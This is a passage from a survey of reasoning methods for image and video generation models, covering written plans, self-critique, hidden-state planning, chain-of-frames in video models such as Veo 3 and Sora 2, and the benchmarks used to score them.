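In 4.5–9.9% of the items, a system answered correctly in text and could draw the correct answer when it was provided, but failed when it had to both find the answer and draw it. A written plan should help most in these cases. Many other failures would remain, since no system scored above 64 even when given the correct answer. Gemini did slightly better with its own answer than with the correct one, which suggests that wrong answers weren't its main problem.

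Liu and colleagues also broke down Gemini's performance on 100 items. On spatial puzzles such as mazes, it described the picture correctly 83% of the time, solved 80% of the puzzles it had described correctly, and drew only 20% of those solutions properly. There were only about nine items of each type, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the pattern resembles BAGEL's trouble with using correct helper pictures. Mazes are also hard to draw, because the model has to reproduce the original exactly and add only the path.

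### Drawing, criticising and redrawing

A critique can respond to mistakes in the finished picture, which a plan written beforehand can't do. In Guo and colleagues' version, a judge compares the picture with the prompt and describes any mismatch. The generator tries to correct the mismatch, and the process repeats until the judge accepts the picture. This raised the GenEval score by 4% over selecting among candidates alone. The result shows that feedback can help, but because the judge was specially designed, it doesn't show whether a model can criticise its own work.

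Liu and colleagues tested self-criticism on the same 200 RIG-Bench items. They scored a fresh set of direct drawings for each comparison, so the changes don't match the differences between scores in the earlier table:

| Change from direct drawing | BAGEL | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the answer first | +6.1 | +7.4 |
| One round of criticism | +3.7 | +7.0 |
| Two rounds of criticism | −3.2 | +9.4 |

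One round of revision helped both models, but a second left BAGEL with worse results than no revision. Each round gives a model another chance to misjudge a correct picture or damage it while editing, and a weaker model is more likely to make either mistake. Writing the answer before drawing worked better for BAGEL and required only one picture.

A model might do better if it could choose when to plan or revise. In *Breaking Dual Bottlenecks*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a unified model to choose between drawing directly, revising its picture and splitting the request into smaller steps. To build the training examples, their system tried drawing directly first. If a separate model rejected the picture, the system revised it up to three times, and it split the request only if the picture failed because the prompt was too complex.

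Reinforcement learning then gave successful attempts a smaller reward if they took more steps than others in the same group. The trained model scored 80.2 on KRIS-Bench, a test of knowledge-based editing. It had also been trained on more than 50,000 new examples, so it's unclear how much of that score came from letting the model choose how much to reason. Such a choice could still help, because thinking raised BAGEL's score on the same benchmark from 60.3 to 66.2 for factual edits but lowered it from 51.7 to 49.0 for procedural ones.

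### Plans that are too long

A detailed plan can make an image less faithful to the prompt. When Gu and colleagues gave Jiang's model the prompt "six vases", it wrote a long plan that mentioned six vases but described only five individually, and it drew seven. For a prompt with a circular rug and a triangular coffee table, the plan added a carpet and gave the table rounded edges, and the model drew the table in the wrong shape.

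To shorten the plans, Gu and colleagues trained the same base model with an extra term in the reward:

$$R_{\text{length}} = -\alpha\, f(R_{\text{image}})\, L(y)$$

Here $L(y)$ is the length of the plan $y$, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $f(R_{\text{image}})$ increases with the quality of the picture. A long plan for an easy prompt, where the picture already scores well, therefore receives a large penalty. The penalty is small for a difficult prompt, so the model can reason at greater length.

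The plans became 54% shorter, and GenEval scores rose by 2.76%. T2I-CompBench scores also rose, though the paper gives the gain as 1.14% in one place and 1.44% in another. More than half of the text was evidently unnecessary on these benchmarks. The prompts in both say what to draw, so the result doesn't show that short plans would be enough for prompts like those in WISE.

### Planning without words

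Some researchers want to remove the written plan and let the model reason in its hidden states, the internal numbers it computes before producing output. Words describe shapes, overlaps and exact positions poorly, and writing a plan and reading it back takes time.

Li and colleagues add two groups of learned inputs to a unified model. The first group encodes the picture's structure, and the second adds its appearance. During training, the first group must help reconstruct a sketch of each training image, showing outlines and positions but no colour or texture. The finished system does not draw sketches. The method raised the base model's GenEval score from 86 to 88 and its T2I-CompBench score from 54.5 to 57.4.

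In *Show, Don't Tell*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) let the model reason while it draws. Their system, LatentMorph, monitors the image tokens as Janus-Pro produces them. When it detects a problem, such as growing uncertainty or drift from the prompt, it summarises the picture so far and passes a correction to the generator without writing any text. On average, it intervened 1.14 times per picture on GenEval and 1.60 on WISE.

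LatentMorph raised Janus-Pro's GenEval score from 80 to 96 and its T2I-CompBench score from 39.2 to 64.5. Having the same model write a plan first, following BAGEL's method, raised the scores to only 83 and 42.7. The comparison is tilted in LatentMorph's favour because it was trained on 20,000 pictures and then on prompts from T2I-CompBench's own training set.

To isolate the effect of hidden-state reasoning, Chen and colleagues also tested a version that had to turn each correction into text and read it back. This version did worse on WISE and on prompts describing impossible scenes. The result supports the idea that words lose useful visual information, although the conversion could also have disrupted the system in other ways.

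Hidden-state planning saves time. Chen and colleagues report that LatentMorph took 44% less time and used 51% fewer tokens than a method that reasons in words while drawing. Li's system needed 1.7 seconds per picture, compared with 15.3 for Jiang's, but Li's has about half as many parameters, so hidden-state planning accounts for only part of the difference.

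## Video frames as reasoning steps

In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed that frames do for a video model what written steps do for a language model. They call this idea chain-of-frames. For example, given a picture of a maze, a video generator can show a dot travelling from the entrance to the exit. Each frame moves the dot a little further, much as each written step advances a calculation.

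The tests used Google's Veo 3 without training it for any of the tasks. The model received a written instruction and an image to use as the first frame, then produced an eight-second video of 192 frames.

### Mazes and mirrored patterns

Wiedemer and colleagues used Veo 3 to make 12 videos for each of 62 tasks and judged the results by eye. The model completed a 4 × 4 sudoku in 67% of its videos and drove a robot to a marked area in 58%. It led a mouse through a maze to some cheese in 17%, and popped numbered bubbles in the right order in only one of the 12.

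The sudoku solution probably came from the language model that Google's service uses to rewrite each prompt, rather than from the video model. Wiedemer and colleagues think so too, but they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a capable language model, couldn't reliably solve the mazes, the robot task or the symmetry task below from the image alone.

"Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners" measures seven other tasks more carefully, allowing up to ten attempts on most of them. On 5 × 5 mazes, a video counted as a success only if a red circle reached the goal without crossing a wall. Veo 3 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on 78% of the mazes, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. A user would still need a way to identify a successful attempt among the ten.

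In the symmetry task, Veo had to mirror a pattern from the left half of a grid onto the right. With the best of ten prompts and one attempt per pattern, it succeeded on 48% of recognisable shapes and 68% of random patterns. These scores count a video as correct if any frame is correct. Veo tends to keep animating a scene after finishing the task, so the last frame can be wrong even when an earlier one was right.

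Veo 3 did worse than guessing on visual analogies that involved reflection or rotation. It tended to repeat the same mistake, reflecting or rotating the object about the wrong axis, so a majority vote over ten attempts lowered its accuracy further.

### Comparisons without a direct answer

A video model can't skip its frames, so it can't answer directly the way a language model can on a word problem. The closest comparison is with an image model that draws only the finished solution. Google's image model Nano Banana matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes but solved none of the irregular ones. This suggests that frames may help with irregular mazes, although the two models differ in much more than their use of frames.

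With training, an image model can also solve a maze in one picture. In *ViGoR-Bench*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an image editor from the Qwen family on 10,000 mazes, first on worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning. Its success rate on mazes of up to 7 × 7 rose from 2% to 97%. This shows that solving a maze doesn't require a sequence of frames, though not that images are better than video, because Veo 3 had no such training.

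Another substitute is to change how gradually the solution appears. In the symmetry task, Veo 3 scored highest when prompted to reflect the pattern "instantly". When it was prompted to fill in the cells one by one, its scores fell to 32% on shapes and 12% on random patterns. The two prompts also differed in other wording, and there were only 25 patterns of each kind. Still, the loss makes sense, because each cell depends only on its mirror image, so filling in the others first doesn't help. Wiedemer and colleagues recommend step-by-step prompts for mazes, where each move depends on the last, but give no comparable scores for them.

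### Longer videos for longer paths

If frames work like written steps, a harder problem should benefit from more of them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking in Frames*, tested this with Wan 2.2, an open video model with 5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 4,000 mazes from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6, with paths of up to 12 moves, and trained a vision-language model to answer the same mazes in words. The table gives the percentage of mazes solved:

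| Trained model | Mazes like those in training | 8 × 8 mazes | 6 × 6 mazes with 13–18 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, moves only | 58.3 | 19.2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, text chain | 72.0 | 22.0 | 0 |
| Wan 2.2, video | 96.0 | 80.0 | 42.0 |

Text chain-of-thought raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on familiar mazes by almost 14 points, but lowered the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 54.9% to 50.5%. The video model scored far higher than either, especially on long paths. Its lead doesn't come only from the frames, because it also had different pre-training.

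The more direct test kept the trained video model fixed and changed the length of its videos. Accuracy on larger mazes and longer paths rose steadily as the videos grew from 61 to 121 frames. At 141 frames, accuracy on long paths fell, though it stayed above the level at 81 frames, the length used in training. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to the model's difficulty with videos much longer than those it was trained on.

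They compare the gain to the benefit of longer reasoning in language models, but the icon's pace could explain part of it. In training, a 12-move path took 81 frames, or about 7 frames per move. An 18-move path in 81 frames leaves only 4.5 frames per move, so the icon has to move faster than it ever did in training. With 121 frames, it again has about 7 frames per move. Pace wouldn't explain the gain on larger mazes whose paths were no longer than those in training.

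In some of the longer videos, the icon took a wrong turn, stopped and went back, which it never did in the training data. Li and colleagues liken this to self-correction but don't report how often it happened.

Extra frames didn't help with tangrams, in which the model had to slide seven pieces into a silhouette. The pieces tended to change shape as they moved, and a longer video gave them more time to do so. An image editor that produced the finished puzzle directly solved 76.0% of new silhouettes, compared with 60.8% for the video model. When the pieces also needed rotating, the scores fell to 43.2% and 22.4%. The image editor had 20 billion parameters, four times as many as the video model, so its size may explain some of its lead.

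### Scoring the frames in between

A generated video can end on the correct frame even if it broke the task's rules earlier, for example by moving a dot through a wall. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) call this "outcome-hacking" in *VIPER*. They measured it on 50 problems where the process matters, generating one video for each. Veo 3.1 solved 66% of the problems when judged by the last frame, but 30% when judged by the whole video. For OpenAI's Sora 2, the figures were 70% and 24%.

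For their main benchmark of 309 problems, they required a correct outcome and a valid process. If $V$ is the set of frames sampled from a video, the score is

$$\text{score}(V) = \mathbb{1}[\text{some } f \in V \text{ meets the goal}] \times \mathbb{1}[\text{every } f \in V \text{ obeys the rules}]$$

When GPT-5 judged videos sampled at one frame per second, Sora 2 scored 23.3% and Veo 3.1 scored 20.3%. Sampling more frames revealed more violations. Veo 3.1's score fell from 28.2% with one frame every two seconds to 15.4% with two frames per second, so even the strict score probably misses some brief errors. With eight attempts per problem, Sora 2 produced at least one valid video for 58.6% of problems.

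Checking the whole path in a maze video is stricter than the usual test of a written chain of thought, which checks only the final answer. The path is the solution to a maze, so a path that goes through a wall is wrong even if it ends in the right place.

*Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that they are not. Its benchmark, MME-CoF, has 59 prompts covering 12 kinds of reasoning: visual detail, path-following, real-world space, plane geometry, solid geometry, physics, rotation, charts, counting, computer interfaces, handling objects and medical images. Each model made six videos per prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored them from 0 to 4. Sora 2 had the highest average, 1.72, and Veo 3 averaged 1.45.

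Veo 3 could trace short paths with few branches and perform single geometric transformations, but it failed on long routes and multi-step folding tasks. In one object-handling task, it created a new cucumber instead of using the intended object. Guo and colleagues conclude that video models are "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own, though they may be useful alongside other models.

The MME-CoF average may even overstate the models' reasoning ability. It combines five qualities, including smoothness and visual stability, and none of them measures correctness alone. Sora 2 scored 2.32 for stability but only 0.59 for following the instruction.

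### Good-looking videos and wrong answers

ViGoR-Bench separates appearance from success on 20 kinds of task, such as sorting rubbish, solving equations and completing jigsaws. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the visual quality of the whole video out of 100. It then marked the last frame as pass or fail, once for visual quality and once for solving the problem:

| Model | Quality of the whole video | Last frames that looked good | Problems solved |
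|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 1.6 | 77.0 | 52.5% | 1.6% |
| Seedance 1.0 Pro | 63.5 | 51.5% | 4.8% |
| Veo 3 | 85.3 | 25.0% | 8.4% |
| Sora 2 Pro | 85.5 | 20.0% | 10.1% |

The two models with the best-looking videos had the worst-looking last frames. They may have solved some problems and then spoiled the solution by continuing to animate. This can't explain most of the failures, though, because Sora 2 Pro scored only 34.8 out of 100 for progress towards the solution during the video.

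Image models did better on the same problems. With a single image, Nano Banana solved 16.3% and the newer Nano Banana Pro solved 46.4%. Han and colleagues also had GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro split each task into a chain of edits for the image models. This raised GPT-image-1 from 13.4% to 19.7% and Nano Banana to 22.3%, but lowered Nano Banana Pro to 40.2%. The gains reflect both the outside planner's ability and the effect of working in steps. Each edit can also introduce an error that carries into later edits, which may be why the strongest image model lost accuracy. BAGEL solved 2.2% without its thinking mode and 2.3% with it.

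### Key frames planned by a language model

A language model can also work out what should happen before the video model generates anything. This is closer to the written plans used for image generation than to chain-of-frames, because most of the reasoning takes place outside the video generator. *VChain* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this with OpenAI's models and a small, 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan.

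Suppose the prompt describes a piece of ice on brown paper in the sun. GPT-4o predicts that the ice will melt and soak the paper. It describes the opening scene for an image model to draw, then writes one edit at a time until the images show the full outcome, which usually takes three to six images. The system briefly fine-tunes Wan on these key frames and their captions, then generates the video from all the captions together.

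Thirty-two people rated videos for 20 scenarios, and the researchers converted the ratings to percentages:

| Method | Physics | Cause and effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 32.0% | 32.8% |
| Prompt expanded by GPT | 38.1% | 42.0% |
| Written steps only | 44.1% | 47.5% |
| Key frames joined by interpolation | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Written steps and fine-tuning on key frames | 58.0% | 62.1% |

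The written steps alone raised the rating for cause and effect by almost 15 points without changing Wan's weights. An ordinary expansion of the prompt accounted for about 9 of those points, so the ordered steps added only 5 or 6. Fine-tuning on the pictures added another 15 points. In a scene where a rubber duck and a rock fall into water, the version with written steps alone left the duck submerged, while the full system showed it floating.

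The full method also raised the rating for individual frame quality from 57.2% to 71.7%, so some of its apparent advantage in reasoning may come from people preferring a better-looking video. Huang and colleagues note that too much tuning on still images can reduce the motion in the result.

### Newer models and realistic scenes

Many early tests used line drawings, which look little like the footage that video models learn from. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, August 2026) mostly uses realistic scenes. Its 27 tasks include mazes, untying knots and moving objects. The researchers kept a task only if at least one leading model solved a sample problem and at least one failed it.

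Each video's score is its progress towards the goal multiplied by how well it follows the rules, so a video that makes no progress or breaks the rules scores badly. Seedance 2.0 came first with 51.0 out of 100. Kling 3.0 scored 44.0, Sora 2 scored 36.7 and Veo 3.1 scored 32.0. These scores aren't comparable with those from ViGoR-Bench, because the tasks and scoring differ.

In an oracle condition, He and colleagues put the full solution into the prompt. This helped some models, but only modestly, so working out the answer wasn't the only obstacle. Some movements are hard to describe precisely in words, and the models often failed to carry out movements the prompt did describe.

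Training on a million synthetic examples helped more. It raised Wan 2.2's score from 15.3 to 55.8 on tasks with the same structure as the training examples, but only from 29.2 to 35.4 on tasks with a different structure. The older Wan 2.1's score on tasks with a different structure fell by 3.6 points.

### When the solution takes shape

The comparison with written steps has a deeper problem in diffusion models, which include Wan. A language model finishes one token before it computes the next, but Wan removes the noise from all the frames together. In the notation Huang and colleagues use, if $x_1$ is the encoded video and $x_0$ is pure noise, training shows the model mixtures of the two,

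$$x_t = t\,x_1 + (1 - t)\,x_0$$

where $t$ runs from 0 to 1. A single value of $t$ applies to the entire clip, so frame 50 doesn't wait for a finished frame 49. The steps that really follow one another are the rounds of noise removal. Without more rounds, a longer video mainly gives the model more positions to compute in parallel, which makes the extra frames more like the meaningless dots than like written results.

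He and colleagues looked for reasoning across these rounds in four open models. They decoded the partly formed videos at several points and compared the solutions visible in them. Between any two of these points, a wrong solution became correct in less than 1% of cases, while one wrong solution replaced another in as many as 25%. In the second half of the process, the visible solution stayed the same about 91% of the time, and the remaining rounds mostly sharpened the picture.

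This is compatible with the reversals in *Thinking in Frames*, because a model could determine early in generation that the icon will turn back. A wrong turn followed by a retreat therefore isn't good evidence that the model detected a mistake while generating the video.
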